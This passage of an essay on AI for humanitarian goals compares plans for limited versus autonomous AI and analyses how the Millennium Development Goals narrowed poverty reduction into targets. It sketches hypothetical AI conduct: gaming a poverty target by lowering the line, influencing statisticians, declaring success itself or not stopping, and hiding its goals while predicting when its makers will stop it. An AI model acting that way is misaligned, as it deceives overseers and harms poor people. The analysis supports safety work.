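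Advocates of a task AI would limit what people ask of the AI, whereas Aguirre would limit the AI itself. His plan would rule out a superhuman general agent even if its only order were to halve extreme poverty. He considers such systems inherently uncontrollable and thinks many dangers would remain even if they obeyed. For example, a few companies could still absorb much of the economy. He leaves open the possibility of a sovereign later. He thinks humanity might one day choose to build something closer to a "wise and powerful" benefactor, but should do so only deliberately and with much better science and governance.

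The caps are the weaker part of this plan, because computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A model that answers questions can use as much computing power as one that acts alone for days. A developer could also turn a permitted model into an agent by adding software that lets it take one step after another. Liability addresses autonomy more directly, but courts can award damages only after harm occurs. Liability therefore prevents harm only if developers fear having to pay those damages.

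Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, focus more on how researchers choose their goals. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. The most relevant here is "generality debt", in which people rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions they should make now. A plan to build AGI first and then let it solve poverty would fall into this trap, because it would let people put off deciding which hardships matter most and consulting those who live with them.

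Another trap is that money or luck may determine researchers' goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that standard without helping anyone in extreme poverty.

They recommend many specific goals instead of one general goal, and want affected communities and other disciplines to help choose them. They can't rule out the reply that researchers only need a better definition of AGI, but they note that people often favour AGI because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. If the field must have one overall goal, they would make it supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is as broad as an open-ended mandate, but they would give it to researchers, who would still have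 to turn it into particular projects and answer to other people for the results.

Their argument is weaker as a claim about engineering, because Microsoft's diagnostic system shows that general models can be useful for a very specific goal. But that example doesn't affect their point about postponed decisions, since Microsoft still had to choose diagnosis as the goal.

### Humanitarian work while stronger AI waits

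In 2019, Wei Dai described a plan that gives humanitarian work to limited AI, which he called an "interim quality-of-life improver". World powers would agree to restrict the development or use of the strongest AI to give safety researchers more time. Meanwhile, people would use weaker, relatively safe systems to cure diseases and solve urgent scientific and technological problems. Wei Dai thought this might be morally right and might also be good politics, presumably because people would more readily accept a long wait for stronger AI if they already benefited from the weaker kind.

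He credited the idea to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah imagined AI systems that understand how to behave normally in human society and help people make better decisions and develop better technologies. As in MIRI's 2017 plan, people could decide later whether they wanted a sovereign. Shah was less sure that the plan needed a global agreement, because limited AI might be competitive without one.

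Wei Dai rated several plans subjectively. His version of the third design in the table, an AI that follows its users' short-term preferences while competing with other AIs, is close to Christiano's act-based agent.

| | Sovereign | Task AI for a pivotal act | Act-based agent | Interim improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low |
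| Reliance on human judgement and good conduct | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Lead needed over competing AIs | High | High | None | None |
| Can give up some capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes |

By these ratings, the interim improver is the easiest of the four to build safely, but it is the only one that needs the world's powers to cooperate first. Its systems might also be weak enough to stay legal under the halt MIRI wants.

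### Whether agents would win anyway

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools will tend to become agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out its advice, and it can learn faster because it chooses what to try and sees what happens. Microsoft's plans support the second point. Suleyman told customers that their most valuable data was the record of real work an agent completes, including its decisions and actions. A company that sold only advice would collect much less of this data.

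Christiano accepts the objection, and his pseudo-genie is meant to address it by removing most of the waiting. Suleyman replies partly on commercial grounds, reporting that a Microsoft model tuned for Excel matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient. That figure is the company's own and is based partly on estimates from published prices. It also compares a specialised agent with a general model, so it doesn't show that a tool that only gives advice can compete with an agent.

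Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. He calls this a collective action problem, which companies and governments would have to solve together. Aguirre relies on law for the same reason. He adds that superhuman AI would take power from the countries and companies racing to build it, instead of giving them more. If they believed this, they would have a selfish reason to stop. But Aguirre also describes companies that hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and they will be hard to convince.

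The objection is therefore strong in an unregulated market, but it matters less for humanitarian work. A health ministry that uses AI to plan vaccinations needs the vaccines to reach children, and it doesn't matter much if another country has a faster agent. Competition threatens such a programme mainly if somebody else's agent causes a catastrophe, or if donors abandon the limited system for one they expect to achieve more.

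### Whether ending a disease takes general abilities

Diagnosing a disease is a small part of ending it. Someone also has to find a treatment, run trials, manufacture the drug, deliver it to remote clinics and persuade frightened people to take it. An AI that did all of this would need to understand chemistry, law, transport and human fears, so it would be general even if its makers called it narrow. Christiano's remarks to Yudkowsky suggest that even one of these steps may need broad knowledge. He saw little hope of telling an AI to do no harm unless it could predict what its user would consider harmful.

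Aguirre and Drexler would divide the work, so that one system might design molecules and another plan deliveries while people decided what to do with the results. Aguirre expects that people can combine tools into sophisticated systems and still oversee them. The eradication of smallpox offers some precedent, since it took a vaccine and a worldwide campaign, but no one person had to master every step.

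But people would be the slowest part of such an arrangement, so managers would be tempted to let another AI coordinate the other parts. If that AI chose which drug to test, where to send it and how to persuade patients, the whole system could have the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to prevent. Dividing the work makes it safer only as long as people themselves make the decisions that connect its parts.

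Microsoft's approach is to use models with general abilities and restrict what they do. This avoids having to build a model with only medical knowledge, but the safety of this approach depends on the restrictions holding as the models become more capable.

Poverty is harder than disease to divide into limited tasks. Limited systems could forecast harvests, diagnose illness or design cheaper batteries, but none of them would settle who should own land or pay more tax. Aguirre would see leaving those decisions to people as an advantage, and he hopes AI tools will help them build better institutions for making them. This approach could well be slower than letting a capable AI decide, and the delay would hurt poor people most.

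## Turning "end poverty" into a target

Anyone who asks an AI to help poor people has to decide what would count as success. Supporters of limited tasks assume that people can narrow a humanitarian aim until an AI can finish it and others can check the result. Supporters of an open-ended mandate expect this narrowing to remove much of what made the aim good. Governments narrowed an aim in this way in the 1990s, when they turned a promise to end poverty into the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs).

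### From a summit promise to a list

In March 1995, 117 heads of state and government attended the World Summit on Social Development in Copenhagen, which committed to eradicating poverty. The summit treated poverty as more than low income. According to *Social Justice in an Open World*, it called for national strategies to reduce "overall poverty in the shortest possible time", with each country choosing its own target date.

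The narrowing began in Paris two months later. *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Hulme, 2023) traces it to the Development Assistance Committee, a forum of aid-giving governments. Their aid budgets were shrinking, and they wanted a message that politicians and voters would understand. A small group asked junior officials to list what the UN summits had promised, then argued about what to keep. Britain and Japan wanted a single goal, to reduce income poverty through economic growth. The Americans replied that "poverty" was an unpopular word in the United States and asked for concrete goals, such as getting children into school. The group settled on a list with income poverty at the top.

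The all-male group also reduced the programme of the 1995 women's conference in Beijing to "progress" toward equality, with a target only for education. It left out a Copenhagen proposal that developing countries spend 20 percent of their public budgets, and donors 20 percent of their aid, on basic social services. Hulme could not establish exactly why, though British officials disliked setting an arbitrary share. Rich countries wrote the document, though poor countries sent representatives to consultations. The final list, published in May 1996, called for halving the proportion of people in poverty by 2015.

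In September 2000 world leaders met in New York and adopted the *United Nations Millennium Declaration* (UN General Assembly, 2000), which included a similar promise. A team under the UN official Michael Doyle then picked 18 of the Declaration's commitments and sorted them under eight goals (Brookings, *The declaration of the millennium development goals*). *The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) stresses that the UN introduced the list to "harmonize reporting" and only later treated it as a plan for governments to follow.

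The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) are organized into goals, targets and indicators. A goal states an aim without a number or date, a target adds both, and indicators track progress toward the target. In UN DESA's *Official list of MDGs* (2015), the first goal is to "eradicate extreme poverty and hunger". Its first target is to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the proportion of people with an income below one dollar a day. The target has three indicators: the proportion of people below $1.25 a day, the poverty gap ratio, which also measures how far below the line poor people are, and the poorest fifth's share of national consumption.

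The goal, target and indicators don't quite match. The goal is to eradicate poverty, but the target is only to halve it. The target also uses a poverty line of $1, while the indicator uses $1.25. The indicators can also move in different directions. If many people rise above the poverty line while the rich gain even more, the first indicator improves and the third gets worse.

### Four ways to halve poverty

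The word "halve" was also open to interpretation. In his Oslo lecture, *The First UN Millennium Development Goal* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Pogge calculated how many extremely poor people each interpretation would allow in 2015. He started from 1,170 million in 2000. Halving that number would leave 585 million.

Halving their share of the population leaves more, because the population grows. In 2000 the world had 6,071 million people, so 19.27 percent were extremely poor. Half of that is 9.64 percent, and 9.64 percent of the 7,197 million people expected in 2015 is 694 million. In general, if $P_b$ is the number of poor people in the baseline year and $W_b$ is the population in that year, the number allowed in 2015 is

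$$N_{2015} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{P_b}{W_b} \cdot W_{2015}.$$

The UN measured progress from 1990 rather than 2000. More people were poor in 1990 (1,292 million), and the population had ten more years to grow. The UN also wanted the share of people in poverty to halve in each region. Pogge simplified this by leaving out the developed countries, which had almost no extreme poverty and slow population growth.

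| What governments halve | Poor people in baseline year (millions) | Population growth to 2015 | Allowed in 2015 (millions) | Reduction from 2000 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of poor people, from 2000 | 1,170 | Not counted | 585 | 585 |
| Share of world population, from 2000 | 1,170 | 7,197 / 6,071 = 1.185 | 694 | 476 |
| Share of world population, from 1990 | 1,292 | 7,197 / 5,265 = 1.367 | 883 | 287 |
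| Share of developing countries' population, from 1990 | 1,292 | 5,967 / 4,115 = 1.450 | 937 | 233 |

A promise that sounds like halving poverty thus meant reducing the number of poor people by one fifth. Pogge's figures changed slightly when he published the argument as an article, *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004). There, the number falls from 1,094 million to 883.5 million, which is still about a fifth.

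Pogge saw this as a retreat from the World Food Summit in Rome, where governments had promised in November 1996 to halve the number of undernourished people. The comparison is a little loose, since undernourishment is not the same as living on less than a dollar a day. The donors in Paris had also used the word "proportion" six months before the Rome summit, so the UN did not invent the weaker wording in 2000.

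Using a share is defensible. A target of 585 million poor people in a population of 7,197 million would have required governments to cut the share by 58 percent, and a target based on numbers would make a country with many births look worse than an equally successful country with few. The 1990 baseline is harder to defend because it counts progress made before the promise. Pogge notes that the number of people in extreme poverty in China fell by roughly 100 million in the 1990s, and that East Asia and the Pacific had already halved its extreme poverty rate by 1999.

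### What the poverty line does to the count

All these figures depend on where statisticians draw the poverty line. The original line, a dollar a day, came from researchers who found in 1990 that six very poor countries had national poverty lines worth about that much. They compared currencies using purchasing power parities (PPPs), conversion rates that allow for differences in prices between countries.

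Pogge, who worked on this with the economist Sanjay Reddy, thought the World Bank's poverty line was far too low. By the time of his lecture, the Bank defined it as what $1.08 a day had bought in the United States in 1993, when the cheapest adequate home-cooked diet there cost about $3 a day. He also thought purchasing power parities (PPPs) made poor people look better off than they were. PPPs cover everything people consume, including services, which are cheap in poor countries but which the poorest hardly buy. In 1993, Bangladesh's currency bought 47 percent less bread and cereal than its PPP implied.

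His third criticism was that the results changed with the year of the price data. Using 1985 prices, the Bank reported nearly equal poverty rates for Nigeria (31.1 percent) and Mauritania (31.4 percent). A year later, using 1993 prices, it reported 70.2 percent for Nigeria and 3.8 percent for Mauritania. Some of the survey data were also new, but the new prices alone raised Nigeria's poverty line by 42 percent and lowered Mauritania's by 61 percent.

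The World Bank's poverty estimates still depend on which year's prices it uses. In The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025), Michailis Moatsos reports three World Bank poverty rates for India in 2011: 22.8 percent using 2011 prices, 16.2 percent using 2017 prices and 27.1 percent using 2021 prices.

The World Bank switched to 2021 prices in its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025). It converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars and rounded the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04. The line rose from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, and the count of people in extreme poverty for 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

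Inflation explains only a small part of the higher line. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) calculates that a line adjusted only for inflation would have been $2.38, which would put about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024 instead of 817 million. Most of the rise in the line came from poor countries raising their own poverty lines, largely because better surveys had found that households consumed more than earlier surveys recorded. The Bank therefore counted more people as poor while also raising its estimate of what the poorest could buy.

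This revision made past progress look faster, because it added 6 percentage points to the poverty rate for 1990 and only 1.5 to the rate for 2022. It could therefore affect a target that compares two years, although the Bank says such revisions mostly shift the whole series up or down without changing the trend.

A higher poverty line can also make a target easier to meet. UNCTAD's *Development and Globalization* (2016) estimates that about 1.9 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, using a line of $1.25 a day. Putting that figure in the last row of Pogge's calculation gives a limit of nearly 1.4 billion extremely poor people in 2015, more than the 1,170 million he had counted in 2000.

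Close to one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, according to the latest estimates. In its September update, the World Bank (2026) put the number at 824.3 million for 2024. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) gives 811 million for 2026 and finds that the rate has not changed since 2019.

### A poverty target for an AI

*The Kozma Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Vota, 2024) proposes to recognise true AGI when a system can devise solutions that end poverty or greatly reduce it. A reader, Nathaniel Calhoun, asked which solutions would be allowed, including whether the AI could override national sovereignty, recommend violence against tax havens, or turn everyone into paperclips so that nobody was poor.

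A usable target has to include answers to such questions. The table gives a draft target for the running example, halving extreme poverty by 2040. For each entry, the last column gives something an AI might do if that entry were blank and the AI followed the rest of the target literally.

| Field | Draft entry | Literal but unwanted solution if blank |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Halve both the share of people below the line and the poverty gap | Help only the people just below the line |
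| Threshold | $3.00 a day in 2021 international dollars, fixed throughout | Persuade governments to adopt a lower line |
| Baseline | 2024, measured by the same method as the final result | Choose 1990 and announce that the work is already done |
| Population | Everyone in the world, with a separate result for each country; anyone who dies early counts as poor | End poverty in a few countries, or let poor people die |
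| Deadline | 31 December 2040 | Postpone the work forever |
| Permitted means | Cash, health care, training and farming advice, if governments and households agree | Seize property, move people by force or overthrow governments |
| Stopping condition | End the programme when the certifier confirms success, or at the deadline | Carry on after success, using ever more resources |
| Upkeep | If the programme succeeds, ten years of support on a fixed budget, then a handover to human agencies | Pay everyone three dollars on survey day and nothing afterwards |
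| Certifier | Independent statisticians whom the AI cannot pay, advise or replace | Declare success itself, or redesign the survey |

The entry for quantity includes the poverty gap because of a simple calculation. With a line of $3.00, an extra $1.50 a day can lift one person from $1.50 to the line, or fifteen people from $2.90. An AI that minimised the share of people below the line would always help the fifteen. The poverty gap is the average shortfall as a fraction of the line, with everyone above the line counted as zero:

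$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{z - y_i}{z}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the poverty line, $y_i$ is what person $i$ has to live on, and $N$ is the population. By this measure the two uses of the money are equally good, since one shortfall of $1.50 equals fifteen shortfalls of ten cents. This removes the AI's reason to neglect the poorest but gives it no reason to put them first.

The number of people in poverty can easily fall while those who remain poor gain little. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, global consumption has risen by 70 percent since 1990, but people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. Income measures also leave out other hardships. Multidimensional poverty, which includes them, has risen for the first time in 15 years, to 1.2 billion people, according to dpa-AFX's *Number Of People Living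 In Poverty Has Risen To 1.2 Bln* (2026). An AI could meet the draft target without reversing that rise.

Fixing the threshold prevents an AI from meeting the target the easiest way, by getting the poverty line lowered. On Our World in Data's figures, going back to the inflation-adjusted line would cut the 2024 count by a third, which is two thirds of the way to halving it. Because the World Bank uses a median of national lines, an AI might need to persuade only a few governments with lines near the middle to lower theirs. But a fixed line also keeps its mistakes, including any that make it too low to buy enough food. A commission of experts advised the Bank in 2016 to leave the line alone until 2030, and the Bank has changed it twice since. Those changes were reasonable for an organisation trying to measure poverty better, but it would be dangerous to let an AI benefit from such changes.

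The population entry has to rule out several kinds of false success. More than half of the world's extremely poor people live in nine economies, so an AI could meet a global target there and ignore everyone else. Deaths among poor people would also bring it closer to the target, because they reduce both the number and the share of people who are poor. The draft counts early deaths as failures, but the AI could still discourage poor families from having children or encourage rich families to have more. A ban on interfering with births would have to go under permitted means.

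That field matters most and is the hardest to fill in. A list of forbidden methods would never be complete, as with the car-painting example. A list of permitted methods is safer but may exclude the best ones. The World Bank calculates that extreme poverty could fall by nearly half if poor workers earned about as much as comparable workers who aren't poor. The draft allows training but not changes to wages or labour law, so it rules out much of what might achieve this. Cash might be enough if someone provided it. Pogge estimated in 2003 that everyone below the dollar line could reach it with another $45 billion a year, a tiny part of rich countries' income. The AI would then deliver the aid, but people would still have to decide to pay for it.

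It is hard to specify when the AI should stop, because people can become poor again after a bad harvest or an illness. Smallpox could not return in this way once nobody carried the virus. By the World Bank's count, 3.7 billion people have less than $8.30 a day, and a single setback could make most of them poor again. If the AI stops as soon as it succeeds, the success may not last. An order to keep poverty from returning has no end date, which makes it an open-ended mandate confined to one subject, rather than a task by Yudkowsky's definition. Having the AI maintain the result for ten years is a compromise that leaves the work after 2050 to people. Even if the order includes an end date, an AI might have reasons not to stop.

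The choice of certifier matters because honest statisticians disagree by millions. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* puts the number of people in extreme poverty in 2026 at 826 million, 15 million more than the World Bank's figure. In March the World Bank (2026) added 21 million people to its 2024 count for one region, mainly because of a new survey in Pakistan. Its global count for 2024 was 817 million in June 2025, 847 million in March 2026 and 824 million that September, all using the same $3.00 poverty line. An AI could therefore change the count without falsifying data if it could influence which surveys the statisticians used.

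With all nine fields filled in, people could check the target, and its wording rules out the crudest abuses. It also leaves out most of the Copenhagen definition of overall poverty. Further targets, for schooling or clean water, could restore some of that. But no statistic in the draft captures the requirement that people accept the methods, so the AI would have to judge what counts as agreement when a hungry family may agree to almost anything.

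### Understanding a goal and being guided by it

A plainly worded goal may seem enough for a modern language model, without all this detail. The model can infer that people who want to end poverty don't want poor people dead, and it can explain why a payment on survey day would be cheating. An AI may seem no more in need of a list of forbidden atrocities than a capable aid worker is.

However, an AI can understand what people want without being guided by it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which decides to put electrodes in their brains. The AI may know that its makers meant something else, but its goal is happiness rather than what they meant, so it uses that knowledge only to predict when they will try to stop it.

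People behave similarly. The Japanese negotiators in Paris understood what the Beijing conference had asked for, which is why their government wanted a weaker version. A tax adviser who knows exactly what a law is for is better at finding ways around it.

A model's answers are weak evidence of what it will do. If someone asks whether bribing statisticians would count as ending poverty, a model that aims to help poor people will answer no, and so will a model that aims only to improve the published figure and avoid being replaced. A more informative test would give the model a task in which it could improve the figure without helping anyone, and observe whether it did so when it had no reason to expect a check.

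The reply shows that understanding is not enough, but it doesn't show that present models lack the right motives. Developers train models to act on what users mean as well as to predict text, and some of that training probably works. Because a model can understand what an instruction means, designers can write "only by methods the people affected would accept" instead of trying to list every forbidden method. The safety of that instruction depends on whether the model follows it when a forbidden method would work better.

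Even a well-meaning AI could not settle every part of a poverty target by understanding people better, because people did not all mean the same thing. Although the word "halve" is clear, halving the share of people in poverty from its 2000 level would have allowed 694 million poor people in 2015, while the UN's reading allowed 937 million. The AI would have to ask which reading its users wanted before it began.

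## What the Millennium Development Goals achieved and what they pushed aside

Governments and aid agencies worked toward the Millennium Development Goals for about fifteen years, so there is a long record of how people pursue narrow humanitarian targets. Health and schooling in poor countries improved a great deal in that time. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the goals and what people neglected because of them.

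### Lives saved beyond earlier trends

In *Change of Pace*, McArthur and Rasmussen (2017) asked what would have happened if poor countries had kept improving only as fast as they had before the goals. For child deaths, for example, they calculated how quickly deaths had been falling in each country and extended that trend to 2015. They counted the difference between projected and actual deaths as lives saved.

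Suppose a country in 2000 lost 100 of every 1,000 children before age five, and this rate had been falling by 2 percent a year. At that pace it would have reached $100 \times 0.98^{15} \approx 74$ in 2015. If the fall sped up to 4 percent a year, the rate would have reached $100 \times 0.96^{15} \approx 54$, and the method would count the difference as about 20 extra lives saved per 1,000 births that year. The example is realistic, since the average annual rate of decline in child deaths in low-income countries rose by more than 2 percentage points.

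Using later data, Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era* put the total at between 20.9 and 30.3 million lives. About two thirds of these people lived in sub-Saharan Africa. The total includes 9.7 to 18.7 million children, 7.7 million people with HIV, about 3.2 million people with tuberculosis, and roughly half a million mothers.

The high and low estimates of children's lives saved differ by nine million because they are based on trends from different years. The higher estimate extends the average trend from 1990 to 2000. The lower one uses the trend from 1996 to 2001 because, as Brookings' *Six things to know about child survival since 2000* explains, many countries had begun to improve in the late 1990s and work on the goals started in earnest only in late 2001.

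McArthur and Rasmussen did not test whether the goals caused any of this, and they doubted that anyone could define the goals as a variable in such a test. Every developing country had the same goals at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group without them. Economic growth or cheaper medicines could explain part of the acceleration. McArthur also had a stake in the subject. He disclosed that he had managed the UN project that recommended a plan for reaching the goals. In *Seven Million Lives Saved*, his earlier study of child deaths, he had distinguished progress toward the goals from progress caused by them.

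Progress sped up on some of the UN's targets and slowed on others. At least 74 million more children finished primary school than earlier trends implied. But on the 2017 figures, 99 million fewer people had access to improved water, and 169 million more were undernourished, than if the trends of the 1990s had continued. Developing countries also lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015, although one of the goals was environmental sustainability.

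Setting a target was evidently not enough. McArthur and Rasmussen point out that global health gained new institutions, private donors and much more public money in these years. They ask which institutions, if any, were responsible for reducing hunger and improving sanitation. The goals probably helped most where well-funded organisations were ready to work on them.

### Where the aid went

Even critics of the goals accept that they helped to raise aid. Todd Moss, one of the best-known critics, called them "tremendously successful at getting the aid budget up" in a 2010 interview with the Center for Global Development. In *More Money or More Development*, Kenny and Sumner (2011) thought only that the goals might have contributed to the increase, and they found weaker evidence that poor countries had changed their policies.

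The goals coincided with a change in what donors paid for. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues compared how rich governments divided their aid commitments among sectors before and after 2000.

| Sector | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social services | 43% | 57% | 55% |
| Education | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Health | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% | 4% | 7% |
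| Water and sanitation | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Economic infrastructure | 32% | 21% | 22% |
| Agriculture | 7% | 5% | 5% |

These are shares of a growing total, so a smaller share did not always mean less money. In 2011 dollars, yearly aid for water and sanitation rose from $3.6 billion in the first period to $5.9 billion in the last, and aid for HIV and related diseases rose from $0.4 billion to $5.7 billion. Aid for agriculture stayed at about $2.8 billion a year in the first two periods, even though the first goal included halving hunger. Food became a top political priority only after prices soared in 2008.

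The campaign for HIV funding may have influenced the goals more than it benefited from them. Nattrass, who studied the HIV target for Fukuda-Parr's project, found that activists had begun to win funding before the goals existed. The head of the UN's AIDS agency made sure that the disease was on the list, and campaigners later got the UN to add a target for access to treatment. They already had a strong movement and used the target to strengthen it, while nobody did as much for small farmers.

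### What the targets left out

The same project, the Power of Numbers, consisted of 11 studies, each of one goal or target. The researchers traced where the target came from and who had shaped it. They looked for changes in spending and in how specialists thought about the subject, and considered which other indicators the UN could have used. They studied effects at the global level, not in particular countries, and judged them by human rights standards and the broader aims of the Millennium Declaration.

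The researchers concluded that every target they studied had drawn attention away from something important. This is partly a matter of judgement, because they could not compare the results with a world without the goals, and worry about this effect was why they started the project. Still, the details make the conclusion fairly convincing.

For gender equality, the UN chose a few measures of schooling, employment and political participation. Sen and Mukherjee found that this choice sidelined all but one of the main points of the 1995 Beijing programme. Equal numbers of girls and boys in school came to stand for equality in general, though a girl can finish school and still have no protection from a violent husband. The education goal covered only primary school and left out adult literacy, secondary schooling and the quality of teaching, all of which governments had promised in 1990 to improve.

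Measles vaccination was one of three indicators for the goal on child deaths, although measles caused only about 4 percent of deaths among children under five. Díaz-Martínez and Gibbons suspected that the UN chose this indicator because vaccination is easy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the other two indicators were death rates from all causes, and an agency that focused only on measles could not have done well on them. Measles may also have caused few deaths by then partly because so many children had been vaccinated.

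The maternal mortality target caused a different problem. The UN wanted countries to cut the number of mothers who die per 100,000 live births by three quarters, but many poor countries don't record deaths well enough to calculate this ratio. Yamin and Boulanger found that effort went into ever more sophisticated statistical models of poor data, while the record systems that clinics need for planning languished. Better models might improve the published figure without helping a midwife decide where to send an ambulance. Donors also favoured separate programmes, such as vaccination, over support for national health systems.

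Some of the targets were small from the start. The slum target was to improve the lives of 100 million people by 2020. Cohen put this at 5 percent of those concerned. In *‘Slum’ Upgrading and ‘Slum’ Eradication under MDG Seven Target Eleven*, Marie Huchzermeyer, a planning scholar in Johannesburg, puts it at just over a tenth of the estimated 924 million people who lived in slums in 2001. The UN expected that number to double within thirty years, so Cohen's figure may refer to the larger future population. By either estimate, the UN could have met the target in full without improving the lives of the great majority of slum dwellers.

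According to Fukuda-Parr and Yamin, in *Lessons for Setting Targets and Selecting Indicators*, these omissions occurred because the UN, with few exceptions, admitted only targets for which it already had agreed indicators and robust data. That excluded the Declaration's promises on democracy, press freedom, the rights of minorities and violence against women. It also excluded "decent work", which was too vague. Governments often have no data on a problem because they have neglected the people who suffer from it, so the rule penalised people who were already neglected.

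Fukuda-Parr and Yamin did not want to abolish targets, but they argued that people had used one list both to rally support and to plan spending. A list that rallies support should be short and ambitious, while a spending plan has to be realistic and cover laws and institutions as well as outcomes. The goals were good for rallying support, and the trouble began when the UN and governments used them as a plan. An AI told to halve poverty would also be using its target as a plan.

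### Progress that counted as failure

Targets can also make good work look bad. *What's Wrong with the Millennium Development Goals?* (Clemens and Moss, 2005) reported that African economies would have to grow by about 7 percent a year from 2000 to 2015 to halve poverty. Only seven of 153 countries had grown that fast over the previous fifteen years. In Burkina Faso, 40 to 45 percent of children were enrolled in primary school. Raising this to 60 percent by 2015 would have been extraordinary by historical standards, but it would have counted as failure because the target was 100 percent.

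The economist William Easterly argued that much of Africa's apparent failure came from how the UN set the targets. In *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (2009), he lists choices the UN never justified, such as whether to count percentage or absolute changes, and whether to measure what people have or what they lack.

These choices can reverse how countries rank. Suppose one country raises the share of its people with clean water from 20 to 50 percent, and another raises it from 80 to 90 percent. The first has extended clean water to another 30 percent of its people, and the second to another 10 percent. But the UN's target was to halve the share without clean water. The second country meets that target because its share falls from 20 to 10 percent, while the first misses it because its share falls only from 80 to 50 percent.

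The poverty target had a similar bias. In a very poor country, most people are far below the poverty line, so growth at first lifts few of them over it. In Easterly's simulation, a 1 percent rise in average income reduces the poverty rate by about 0.5 percent in the poorest countries and by 4 percent in the richest. Africa therefore needed faster growth than other regions to achieve the same reduction in poverty. Africa was growing at a record rate at the time, but officials repeatedly said it would miss every goal.

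Clemens, Kenny and Moss (2005), in *The Trouble with the MDGs*, feared that calling countries failures for missing the goals would weaken support for aid in rich countries and for reform in poor ones. They did not yet have evidence that this had happened. Jan Vandemoortele, who helped to draw up the goals, later said that the UN had derived the numbers from global trends and never meant them for single countries. His account shifts the blame to the officials who graded countries by them. But the labels were misleading, since the region that officials called a failure accounts for most of the extra lives saved in McArthur and Rasmussen's estimate.

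An AI could make a worse version of this mistake. If its utility function gave 1 for each country that met the target and 0 for each that missed it, the AI would have no reason to help a country too far behind to reach it.

### "Cities Without Slums"

The best-documented case of harm concerns the slum target. The official aim was a "significant improvement" in slum dwellers' lives (UN-HABITAT, 2005). But the target came with a slogan, "Cities Without Slums", from a partnership that UN-HABITAT, the UN's housing agency, had founded with the World Bank in 1999. A city can improve slum dwellers' lives by bringing water and drains to where they live, but it can also fulfil the slogan by demolishing their homes.

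Huchzermeyer argues that the slogan "Cities Without Slums" replaced the target. UN-HABITAT's leaders repeatedly told governments that the slogan was the goal. The agency also published careful advice on how to improve slums, but its deputy director admitted in 2008 that the main readers were academics and students, not the ministries it was written for.

In 2005 South Africa's housing minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, presented the plan to eradicate slums by 2014 as part of the country's commitment to the Millennium Development Goals. Two years later the province of KwaZulu-Natal passed a law to eliminate slums. Section 16 could compel landowners and municipalities to evict people who occupied land or buildings unlawfully. Abahlali baseMjondolo, a movement of shack dwellers, challenged the law, and the provincial minister defended it in the High Court as a way to address the goals.

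The movement lost there but appealed. In October 2009, in *Abahlali Basemjondolo Movement SA v Premier of the Province of Kwazulu-Natal*, ten of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges held that section 16 was invalid. According to the court's summary, the section gave the provincial minister too broad a power, partly because it extended to land and buildings that were not slums. The province had argued that nobody had yet put the law into practice, so the case is evidence of how officials used the goals, not of evictions under that law.

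South African cities were evicting people regardless of the Millennium Development Goals. Miloon Kothari, the UN's investigator on housing, toured the country in April 2007. In *Preliminary observations as of 24 April 2007*, he reported evictions in the middle of the night and without the consultation required by law. He thought many of them served to gentrify inner cities and attract investors. A year later he suggested that there "may have been a misunderstanding" of the goals, a remark quoted in Huchzermeyer's *Cities with ‘Slums’* (2011). She also blames the evictions on the wish to make cities look competitive and on preparations for the 2010 football World Cup.

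The sources show that officials used the slogan to justify laws and policies against informal settlements, but no one has shown how many evictions it caused. The case is evidence against vague ambitions at least as much as against narrow targets. The target was modest, and cities could have met it without moving anyone. The slogan described a much grander result and did not restrict the means, so officials who already wanted the slums gone could choose their own.

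### Wells, clinics and what the indicator missed

Other harms are harder to connect to the goals. Langford and Winkler, in the Power of Numbers project, criticised the water target for ignoring whether water was clean and affordable. The indicator counted people who used an "improved" source, such as a protected well, and did not require anyone to test the water. In Bangladesh, many such wells draw groundwater containing arsenic, which can cause cancer. People drilled many of them before 2000, partly to avoid germs in ponds and rivers, so the goals did not create the danger. But an indicator that counts wells by type gives officials no reason to test for arsenic.

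India's programme of paying women to give birth in health facilities, which began in 2005, raises a similar doubt. Many more women have since done so, but researchers have disagreed about whether the payments reduced deaths. One of the goals' indicators was the share of births with a skilled attendant, and the programme would have raised that share even where clinics had no blood for transfusions. The example illustrates how such an indicator can mislead, but it does not prove that the goals distorted Indian policy, because India had its own reasons for wanting safer births.

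Yamin and Boulanger also cite studies that found a rise in coercive population control, which they thought might be connected with attempts to meet the goals. The link is too tentative to count as a finding, but it would not be surprising, because fewer births make several of the targets easier to reach.

### A much longer list

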